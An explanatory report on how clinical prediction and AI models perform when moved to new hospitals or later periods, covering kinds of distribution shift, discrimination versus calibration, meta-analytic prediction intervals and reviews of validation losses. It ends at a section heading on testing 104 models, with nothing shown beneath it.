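# What clinical external validation shows about distribution shift and the evaluation of AI systems

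## What are external validation and distribution shift?

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that turns a patient's data, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, into an estimated risk or a diagnosis. Researchers often build one from the records of a single hospital or health system, and other hospitals then consider adopting it. External validation means testing the unchanged model on patients from another place or a later time. Distribution shift means any difference between the data the developers used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use.

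Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects 10–15% of hospital inpatients. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on one US health system's records to estimate each inpatient's risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. On 27,603 held-out hospital stays that began after 1 January 2017, the model reached an AUC of 0.81 for moderate-to-severe injury, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then ran the same model on records from five other health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. For kidney injury of any severity, the model's AUC at one of the five was 0.71, while a model of the same design refitted on that system's own data reached 0.83. The local records therefore contained information that could have supported better predictions than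 the imported model made.

This test used stored records, and no doctor acted on the predictions, but it closely resembles what a hospital does when it starts using a model developed elsewhere. Models do not always perform worse at new hospitals. *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2020) tested a single-centre model for the same condition at other hospitals, with about 500,000 admissions in all, and found that it ranked patients about as well there as at the original centre.

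### Internal, temporal and geographic validation

The crudest way to evaluate a model is to test it on the same patients whose data trained it. This overestimates its performance, because part of what the model learned is noise specific to those patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how large the overestimate can be in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. On each sample, they fitted a model to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten noise variables. A model fitted to the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. In the small samples, the AUC measured on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high.

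Internal validation corrects for this using only data from the development population. Developers can split the data at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other, called the held-out test set. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the patients into k groups (usually five or ten), train on all groups but one, score on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. In the bootstrap, they draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, and rebuild the model on it. They score the rebuilt model on both its own sample and the original data, and the gap between the two scores estimates the optimism. They repeat this several hundred times and subtract the average gap from the original model's score. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", since both come from the same source.

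Temporal validation uses patients from the same or a similar setting in a different period, normally a later one. Geographic validation uses patients from other centres. The kidney study uses all three designs: a random 15% of the stays up to the end of 2016, the stays from 2017 onwards, and the five outside systems. Collins and colleagues classify a split by date as internal validation when developers make it while building the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) counts temporal validation as external, and this report does the same.

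Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999), in *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, distinguished reproducibility from transportability. A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately for new patients from the population it was developed on, and transportable if it predicts accurately for patients from a different but plausibly related population. Internal validation can only show reproducibility. Temporal validation adds evidence on whether the model stays accurate as patients and care change at one site, but not on how it would perform with another hospital's equipment and practices. Geographic validation tests transportability only to the extent that the new site differs from the original. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, ask researchers to state how closely the development and validation data resemble each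 other, because a test at a near-identical hospital is mostly another test of reproducibility.

### How external validation became a separate step

The problem dates back to the beginnings of computer diagnosis. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that a program in Leeds diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each case. The program used Bayes' rule to combine how common each of seven diseases was with how often each symptom accompanied it. Both sets of frequencies came from real patients.

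Those frequencies did not hold everywhere. Hasman noted in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999) that hospitals with different referral policies see each disease at different rates. Clinicians at other hospitals also interpreted the terms on the data form differently, which he thought could make the program dangerous. Hospitals had to train their staff before they got the full benefit. Still, in a study of 16,737 patients at UK hospitals, diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with the program in use.

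By the end of the 1990s, methodologists had turned such experience into a general requirement. Justice and colleagues treated a prognostic system as a black box, to be judged only by its predictions. They proposed a hierarchy of increasingly varied tests, covering other periods, places, methods of data collection, spectra of disease and lengths of follow-up. In their view, evidence that a system generalizes builds up by degrees, like support for a scientific hypothesis. Altman and Royston (2000), in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model*, took validation to mean establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those used to develop it, and distinguished statistical from clinical validity. In 2013 *Prognosis research strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a statement of standards for the field, listed external validation as a separate phase between developing a model and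 studying its impact on care.

### AUC, calibration and errors at a threshold

The usual metrics measure different aspects of performance, and a shift can worsen one without changing another. Five invented patients are enough to calculate each metric by hand.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Kidney injury? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.40 | No |
| C | 0.20 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | No |
| E | 0.05 | No |

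AUC is the chance that the model gives a random case a higher risk than a random non-case. Two cases and three non-cases make six pairs. Patient A ranks above B, D and E, which gives three correct pairs. Patient C ranks above D and E but below B, which gives two more. The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

Calibration concerns the size of the predicted risks. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should go on to have the outcome. A simple summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of observed cases divided by the sum of the predicted risks. Here two cases occurred and the risks add up to 1.35, so the ratio is 1.48, and the model predicted too little injury overall. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the patients' risks. Halving every risk in the table would leave the AUC at 0.83 but double the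 ratio to 2.96.

The observed-to-expected ratio has a blind spot of its own, since overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others. The calibration slope covers it. Analysts fit the equation

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

and b is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to zero, a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a true risk of 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and a prediction of 10% to a true risk of 25%.

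Riley and colleagues give two examples in which one measure alone would be misleading. A model predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack was built on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, so its average prediction was almost exactly right, but its slope was 0.72 and it overstated the risk for patients with predictions above 20%. A model predicting breast cancer recurrence had a reasonable slope of 1.10, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.27 because its predicted risks were too low across most of the range.

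Many hospital systems turn the predicted risk into an alert that fires above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, the alert fires for A and B in the table. Sensitivity is the share of cases that trigger the alert, here one of two. Specificity is the share of non-cases that do not trigger it, here two of three. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here one of two.

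*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008–2010 and applied to 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis. Compared with its performance in the original period, the model would miss one more of the 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. Its sensitivity would fall by roughly nine percentage points and its specificity by roughly eight.

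### The kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a patient's predictors and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a case and Y = 0 otherwise. A hospital's patients are draws from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of predictors and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of predictors and outcome, P(X, Y), differs between the development data and data from a new hospital or a new year. P(X) describes which patients turn up, P(Y) describes how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X), which a prediction model tries to estimate, is the risk for a patient with given predictors. Terms for changes in these parts vary. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), on emergency admissions, uses "data drift" for a change over time in P(X) and "concept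 drift" for a change in P(Y|X).

**The distribution of the predictors, P(X), can shift.** In the study by Song and colleagues, patients aged 66 or over accounted for 36% of stays at the source system, 60% at one target system and 21% at another. If P(Y|X) stays fixed and the model has estimated it correctly, each patient's predicted risk remains correct after such a change, but the AUC can still change. Removing patient E, the easiest non-case, from the table above leaves four pairs, three of them correct, and lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.75, although the model and the remaining patients are the same. Van Calster and colleagues note that, in general, a model separates cases from non-cases less well where patients are more alike. Statisticians call the make-up of a sample, including how much risk varies between its patients, its case mix.

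Predictors can also shift within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) found that the daily share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The rise suggests that the alert system was receiving different patient data, but we can't tell from the rise alone how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

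**A shift in the outcome rate, P(Y).** When only the outcome rate changes, and cases and non-cases each look as they did before, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but positive predictive value and calibration change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. At these rates, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both kinds of centre would flag 208 cancers and 74 benign tumours among 1,000 patients at oncology centres, giving a positive predictive value of 74%. Among 1,000 patients at the other centres, it would flag 80 cancers and 90 benign tumours, giving a value of 47%. Real sites seldom differ only in outcome rate. In the ovarian study, the AUCs also differed, ranging across the models from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres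 and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

**A shift in the outcome given the predictors, P(Y|X).** EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37. Patients with the same recorded predictors must therefore have faced a lower risk than before, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so it did not reveal the change.

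**A shift in measurement** occurs when hospitals record X or the outcome differently. Of the 38,920 variables in the kidney study's source data, only 1,933 were present in all six health systems. Even a shared variable can differ in meaning. In another study of ovarian tumours, with 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. Outcome measurements can differ too. A review of 27 studies of models for delirium found that the recorded incidence varied widely because the studies used many different assessment methods, applied anywhere from once to several times a day. Van Calster and colleagues, who report the last two examples, add that more careful measurement at the new site can make a model perform worse, because the model learned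 from less careful measurements.

In practice these shifts occur together, and telling them apart takes deliberate work. In *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, researchers at the University of Michigan rebuilt a kidney-injury model that DeepMind had developed on a 94% male population of US veterans. After they extended it with Michigan data, it performed better for women at Michigan but worse for women in the veterans' system. The gap persisted when the team matched women across the two systems on their characteristics, so a difference in measured P(X) could not fully explain it. The team suspected differences in how the veterans' hospitals treated men and women.

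Not every shift causes harm. In *Validation of a cancer population derived AKI machine learning algorithm* (2025), a model built at a cancer hospital still performed well among intensive-care patients, who suffered kidney injury far more often. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) found that models transferred successfully from academic to community hospitals, but not from community to academic hospitals.

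### What a held-out test set estimates

Write f for the model and ℓ(f(X), Y) for the error it makes on one patient. Scoring the model on n held-out patients gives the average error

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and as n grows this average approaches the expected error under the development distribution P(X, Y). A held-out test set thus estimates expected performance on new draws from the same source. (For AUC the average runs over pairs of patients, and the reasoning is the same.) It is the right quantity for a hospital whose future patients resemble its past ones. A hospital that imports the model needs the expected error under its own distribution, from which the test set contains no draws. Extra held-out patients from the source make the first estimate more precise, and they add nothing about the second unless someone can argue that the two distributions agree where it matters.

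## How much do models lose at new hospitals?

In several reviews comparing models' scores at development and at external validation, a typical model loses 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC on patients from a new source. Individual results range from clear gains to losses that leave a model no better than chance.

### Average losses

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, searched for later external validations of 127 newly proposed risk models and found them for only 32. The median loss in AUC was 0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none. The median loss was 0.04 when the validators included some of the developers and 0.05 when they did not. The two medians may come from different models, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence that developers test their own models more favourably.

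Machine-learning models show losses of a similar size. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models that give early warning of deterioration in intensive-care patients. Of 572 studies published up to December 2023, 84 tested their model at a geographically separate hospital, and 82 of those reported an AUC. The average loss was 0.037 (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), estimated with a statistical model that gives little weight to extreme results. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, which puts the median loss close to 0.05. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted complications such as sepsis, which is a little surprising because hospitals record deaths far more consistently than sepsis.

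*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 medical imaging algorithms. External performance was lower for 70 of them, by at least 0.05 for 42 and by at least 0.10 for 21. The original studies used different performance measures, so Yu and colleagues could not pool the results into one average. They expected algorithms developed on more data to transfer better, but Radiology Business quotes them as finding no statistically significant effect of the size of the development dataset or the number of institutions that contributed to it. The 86 algorithms covered many different diseases and types of scan, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

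The review by Rockenschaub and colleagues is the most recent of these counts, and its result is close to the one Siontis and colleagues obtained ten years earlier. Newer reviews do not always help measure the loss. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), on AI for three-dimensional mammography, covers 13 studies, only one of which reported both an internal and an external group of patients. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) gives a pooled AUC of 0.93 for internal validation and 0.90 for external validation, but the first figure comes from 15 studies and the second from eight, so the difference of 0.03 was not measured on a single set of algorithms.

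### Losses as a share of the AUC above 0.5

Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, a model with an AUC of 0.80 has only 0.30 of useful performance to lose. Many reviews therefore report the change relative to that part:

relative change = (AUC at validation − AUC at development) / (AUC at development − 0.5) × 100%.

A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.70 loses one third of its 0.30 margin over chance (0.50). In the kidney-injury study by Song and colleagues, the model started at 0.81. It lost 42% of its margin at the worst of the five outside systems, where it scored 0.68, and 3% at the best, where it scored 0.80.

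Percentages on this scale look large because the denominator, the starting AUC minus 0.5, can never exceed 0.5. A raw drop of 0.05 is therefore always a relative loss of at least 10%. The same raw drop is a larger percentage for a model that started out weaker. A drop of 0.10 is a loss of 22% from a starting AUC of 0.95 and 67% from 0.65. This is a reasonable way to express how much of a model's ability to rank patients has gone, but readers can easily mistake "a loss of one third" for a fall of one third in the AUC itself.

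Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) used this scale in the largest of the reviews, *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*. They searched for external validations of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and March 2015, found 2,030, and analysed 1,846. The median AUC was 0.77 at development and 0.73 at validation. The median loss on this scale was 11.1%, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 32.4% to a gain of 2.7%. The average AUC loss of 0.037 in intensive care would also be about 11% for a model that started at an AUC of 0.85.

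The paper's abstract reports that 1,333 validations (81%) had a lower AUC than at development, but the counts in the full text support a smaller share. Both AUCs were available for 1,147 validations. The AUC fell in 795 of these (69%) and was equal or higher in 352 (31%). Subtracting those 352 from all 1,685 validations that reported an AUC gives 1,333, so the abstract's figure seems to include validations that had no development AUC for comparison.

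The losses depended strongly on how different the new patients were. For 1,702 of the validations, clinicians compared the new patients with the development population on five points: care setting, inclusion criteria, type of treatment, treatment era and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% in closely related populations, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distantly related ones. Only 123 of these validations, or 7%, used closely related populations, so the overall median mostly describes losses in less similar populations. Wessler and colleagues warn that seemingly subtle differences can matter a lot. A model developed on everyone who arrives at an emergency room may do worse when it is used only on patients who are admitted to the hospital.

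They also found that models performed 9.8 percentage points better on the relative scale in tests published in the same article as the model than in tests by unconnected authors. Adjusting for relatedness and other study features shrank the gap to 5.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 11.9). Part of the raw gap may therefore arise because developers test their models on patients more like the ones in the development data.

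### The spread between sites

An average over many hospitals may be a poor guide to how a model will perform at the next one. Of the ten models with the most validations in the review by Wessler and colleagues, the table shows the eight with an available development AUC.

| Model | Patients | Validations | AUC at development | Median AUC at validation | Range at validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
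| Additive EuroSCORE | Cardiac surgery | 86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.90 |
| EuroSCORE II | Valve disease | 65 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.40–0.87 |
| GRACE | Acute coronary syndrome | 53 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.95 |
| STS (valve) | Cardiac surgery | 51 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.45–0.85 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Arrhythmia | 45 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |
| CHADS2 | Arrhythmia | 37 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.87 |
| ICH score | Stroke | 27 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.94 |
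| ACEF | Cardiac surgery | 26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.87 |

For every model, the range between sites is much wider than the difference between the development AUC and the median. Some of this range is due to chance. The median validation had 861 patients and 68 outcome events. At that size, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, by a standard formula for sampling error. Across 50 validations of that size, the lowest and highest AUCs would be far apart even if the model performed identically everywhere.

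Meta-analysts separate chance from real differences by calculating a prediction interval. They first estimate τ, the standard deviation of true performance between sites, after allowing for the sampling error within each site. They then combine it with SE, the standard error of the pooled average:

prediction interval ≈ pooled average ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where t is close to 2 when there are many sites. The interval covers the performance that one could expect at a new site. A confidence interval leaves out τ² under the root and describes only how precisely the average is known. Testing at more sites makes SE smaller, but it does nothing to τ.

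*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to eight models, using records of about 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries. It tested one model, which Wang and colleagues had developed in China, in 24 clusters (hospitals, cohorts or countries). The model predicts death in hospital from a patient's age and any history of hypertension or heart disease. Its AUC was 0.88 in the development data, but its pooled AUC across the clusters was 0.77. The confidence interval was 0.73 to 0.80, but the prediction interval was wider, at 0.63 to 0.87. At a new hospital, the model might therefore perform almost as well as its developers reported, or it might rank a patient who died above one who survived only 63% of the time.

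The accuracy of the predicted risks varied even more. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. For every 100 deaths the model predicts, a new hospital might have anywhere from 23 to 189. The developers had not published the model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk, so de Jong and colleagues had to approximate it from a chart. An error in that constant would shift the ratio in the same direction at every hospital, so it could explain the low average but is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

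*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model by Debray and colleagues for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. Debray and colleagues tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 19% of whom had a clot. The ratio of expected to observed cases (the inverse of the ratio above) averaged 1.02, which is almost perfect, but this average concealed large errors in opposite directions. The ratio's prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population where 100 patients had clots, the model might predict 38 or 272. The AUC was more stable, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 0.73, but mediocre, and Riley and colleagues report that the model was inadequate without further work.

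### Why calibration usually suffers more than discrimination

In both examples discrimination, the ranking ability that AUC measures, varied less than calibration did, and Van Calster and colleagues consider this the usual pattern. The form of a typical model helps to explain it. A logistic regression model calculates risk as

log-odds of the outcome = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where the x's are the patient's predictors, the b's are their weights and a is the intercept. Suppose that better treatment at a new hospital halves every patient's odds of dying. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% then has a true risk of 33%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 11%. Every prediction is too high, but the patients are still in the right order. To damage the ranking, a shift must change the relative importance of the predictors, make them noisier or make the patients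 more alike.

Baseline risk often differs between hospitals. Riley and colleagues' 2016 article lists standards of care, treatment strategies and screening programmes that catch disease earlier as causes. One of its examples is a model of mortality after breast cancer, which Snell and colleagues tested in eight countries. The prediction interval for the calibration slope ran from 0.41 to 1.58. When they re-estimated the baseline mortality rate for each country and left the predictor weights unchanged, the interval narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08. In this example, most of the variation came from the baseline rate, which was the easiest part of the model to replace.

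Correcting a model's intercept alone isn't always enough, because it doesn't fix predictions that are too extreme. The Wang model's calibration slope had a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66, so its predictions were probably too extreme almost everywhere. De Jong and colleagues suggest that overfitting during development may explain slopes below 1.

Poor calibration can cause harm even when a model ranks patients by risk acceptably. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis was developed in patients referred to hospital outpatient clinics, and 3% of its low-risk group had a clot. When Oudega and colleagues applied it in primary care, 12% of the low-risk group had one. A family doctor who used a low score to rule out a clot would have been wrong four times as often as the original figures implied.

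The reviews focus on AUC mainly because the original studies reported it. Only 53% of the validations that Wessler and colleagues analysed gave any measure of calibration, and 86% of the models in their registry had no external information on calibration. AUC can also miss failures of timing. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 international competition to predict sepsis, in which the entries' AUCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored whether warnings came in a useful window, from 12 hours before sepsis began to three hours after. By that measure, the predictions at the new hospital scored worse than making no predictions.

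### Models that held up or improved

In almost a third of the comparable validations in cardiovascular medicine, the AUC was at least as high as in development, so a loss is likely but far from certain. In the table above, the median AUC of ACEF equalled its original value, and that of GRACE was only 0.03 lower. The single-centre kidney model that Churpek and colleagues tested also kept its AUC at other hospitals.

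QRISK2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, did well in one of the most demanding external validations. Its developers used the records of 355 general practices in England and Wales. Independent researchers tested it on about 1.6 million patients from other practices, and Riley and colleagues analysed the results separately for 364 of those practices. The average AUC was 0.83, with a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88. Even with an AUC near 0.76, the model would be useful for ranking patients. Among women, the ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.01, and the predictions were accurate in every age group. The older Framingham score had an overall ratio of 1.03 among women, but it overestimated the risk for those aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74.

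Among the COVID-19 models, the 4C Mortality Score best kept its ability to rank patients by risk. Its AUC was 0.79 in the development data and 0.80 when pooled across six clusters, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86. Its calibration transferred less well, with a prediction interval of 0.21 to 2.39 for the observed-to-expected ratio. A hospital could therefore have relied on the score to rank patients, but not to predict their actual risks.

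QRISK2 and the 4C score were both developed with data from hundreds of practices or hospitals, but that variety may not explain their success. Yu and colleagues' result for imaging is one reason for caution, and another is that Churpek and colleagues' model succeeded despite being developed at a single centre. QRISK2 also had the advantage of moving between general practices within one national health system.

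Large gains are suspect. In intensive care, 5.5% of results improved by more than 0.05, and Rockenschaub and colleagues take such increases as a sign that the two groups of patients were not comparable. Yu and colleagues note that an external score can be misleadingly high if the new images are all easy cases or contain clues unrelated to the disease, such as text printed on the scan. The algorithm with the largest gain in their review had been tested on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. The relative scale can also exaggerate gains. The rise of CHA2DS2-VASc from 0.61 to a median of 0.66 counts as a 45% improvement on that scale, yet the model still ranks patients poorly.

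### Which results reach the published record

Most models are missing from these averages because they are never externally validated. Siontis and colleagues estimated that a new model had a 16% chance of being externally validated by different authors within five years. In cardiovascular medicine, 58% of the models had no external validation at all. For stomach cancer, *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* (2019) found no external validation for 81 of 101 models, and a median loss of 0.029 for the rest. In intensive care, however, the share of studies with an external validation rose from about 7% in 2018 to about 24% within five years.

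Models that were never externally validated would probably have done worse. Among cardiovascular models, those without a validation came from smaller samples, with a median of 1,227 patients against 2,130 for the others, and small samples make overfitting more likely. Rockenschaub and colleagues also note that researchers who plan an external test from the start may build models that transfer better, so the true average loss among all models could be larger than their study measured.

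Selective publication would push the averages in the same direction. Of the 32 external validations for stomach cancer, 22 appeared in the same study as the model, where the developers could decide whether to include them. Some journals require an external validation for any new model. Van Calster and colleagues think this requirement may lead researchers to report a favourable result from one setting, and Collins and colleagues expect it to encourage tests on samples that are too small or unrepresentative. A single favourable test can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. A COVID-19 model by Xie and colleagues had an AUC of 0.89 in the development data and 0.98 in the original paper's validation data, but its pooled AUC was 0.75 in the nine clusters where de Jong and colleagues tested it.

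Nobody has measured how many unfavourable results stay unpublished. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in their data, though it would be hard to detect among such varied studies. Some features of the reviews exaggerate the losses. Where a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal score, which is usually partly due to luck. Many development AUCs in the cardiovascular review were also too high because the developers had calculated them on the patients used to fit the model, so part of the apparent loss was not a real drop in performance. Wessler and colleagues also lacked the patient-level data to separate differences in case mix from faults in the models, a question that Gulati and colleagues later addressed with 158 validations.

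The record is also narrow. It mostly covers models that researchers have published in full, so it provides less evidence about commercial products such as Epic's sepsis model. In intensive care, 70 of the 84 studies with an external validation used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used nothing else. MIMIC comes from a single hospital. The average loss of 0.037 therefore largely reflects moving models between a few American data sources, and there is much less evidence about the loss at hospitals in other countries.

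## How much of the loss is distribution shift?

Distribution shift may explain only part of the drop in AUC at a new hospital. Some of the drop may come from an original score that was too high, or from new patients whose risks are too similar for any model to rank well. The best evidence on the size of each part comes from cardiovascular medicine, where one research group reran 104 published models on individual patient records. In those tests, roughly half of the lost AUC came from a narrower range of patients, and the rest came from predictions that were wrong for the new patients.

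### Why a score can fall

Optimism inflates the original score, so later losses should be measured from a corrected score, for example one adjusted with the bootstrap. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, uses a bootstrap-corrected AUC as its benchmark. The correction doesn't remove all the inflation, because shortcuts and leaked information also raise held-out scores.

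A narrower case mix lowers the AUC even when every predicted risk is correct. Researchers can detect a narrower case mix without outcome data by comparing the spread of predicted risks at the two hospitals.

Sometimes the new hospital treats kinds of patients that were rare or absent in the development data. The model then has to extrapolate, and a rule learned from patients aged 40 to 70 may fail for those aged 90. If this causes the drop in performance, the errors should cluster among the unfamiliar kinds of patients, and the model should perform as well as before on the familiar ones.

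The link between predictors and outcome, P(Y|X), can also change. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, attribute this to differences between hospitals in standards of care and in unrecorded factors, such as genetic alterations. The natural check is to refit the model on patients at the new hospital, using the same predictors. If the refitted model does much better, the old weights were wrong for that hospital. But an overfitted model also has wrong weights, so this check is conclusive only if the old model worked at its own hospital on patients it wasn't trained on.

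Optimism from overfitting is present from the start and does not grow, so following a model over time is another way to rule it out. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney-injury models that Davis and colleagues built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk, while the actual rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

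A difference in measurement looks the same as a changed link, because the model receives only the recorded values. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine how staff take and record the measurements, or ask several people to measure the same patients. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, eight radiologists judged the same 100 scans of liver cancer for invasion of small blood vessels. The AUC of their judgements ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, and differences between patients cannot explain that range. Outcomes are open to interpretation too. When seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Hospitals may also define outcomes differently, as often happens with sepsis.

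Chance can raise or lower a score, and the confidence interval shows by how much. Chance could easily explain a poor result at one small hospital, but not a fall in the median across hundreds of validations.

These causes can also cancel each other out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examines a statistical test that compares only the AUCs at the two sites. When the new patients were more varied but the predictors had weaker effects, the test wrongly found no difference between the populations. When the case mix differed but the predictors had similar effects, it wrongly indicated a problem. The AUC can therefore stay the same even when the distribution has shifted.

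### A changed outcome rate

An example shows how much a change in the outcome rate alone can matter. Suppose a yes-or-no test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 at two hospitals, and each hospital uses it on 1,000 patients.

| | Outcome rate 20% | Outcome rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| False alerts | 160 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |

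For a yes-or-no test, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.8 at both hospitals. The test separates cases from non-cases as well at the second hospital as at the first, but five out of six alerts at the second are false, so staff there might well conclude that the test had stopped working.

Predicted risks need a matching correction. The odds of the outcome fall from 1 to 4 at the first hospital to 1 to 19 at the second, a factor of 4.75. If cases look the same at both hospitals, and so do non-cases, every patient's odds fall by that factor, and a predicted risk of 50% should become 17%. In a logistic regression model, subtracting 1.56 (the natural logarithm of 4.75) from the intercept corrects every prediction.

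*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide to reporting prediction studies, notes that sites with very different outcome rates may also differ in case mix, because the outcome depends on patient characteristics, both those the model includes and those it leaves out.

### The model-based AUC

To separate the effects of case mix and wrong predictions, researchers can calculate the model-based AUC, which is the AUC a model would have at the new hospital if all its predicted risks were correct. The calculation uses the new patients' predicted risks but not their actual outcomes.

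In an invented example, 100 patients at the development hospital have a risk of 10% and another 100 have a risk of 50%. The model predicts both risks correctly, and its AUC is 0.74. At a new hospital, the two groups have risks of 20% and 40%. The average risk is still 30% and the predictions are still correct, but the model-based AUC is only 0.62 because the two risks are closer together. If the predictions were instead wrong in a way that lowered the AUC calculated from actual outcomes to 0.58, the total loss would be 0.16, of which 0.12 would come from case mix and 0.04 from the wrong predictions.

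The general formula considers every pair of patients. If the predictions are correct, the chance that patient i is a case and patient j is not is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), where p is the predicted risk. The model-based AUC is the share of this probability that falls on correctly ranked pairs:

model-based AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) · cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ),

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

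An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, which makes patients appear more varied than they are and inflates the model-based AUC. The gap between the model-based and observed AUC therefore reflects overfitting as well as any change in the link between predictors and outcome. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a variant that first recalibrates the predictions to the new patients, so that it also reflects errors in the model's weights.

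### Testing 104 models on trial data

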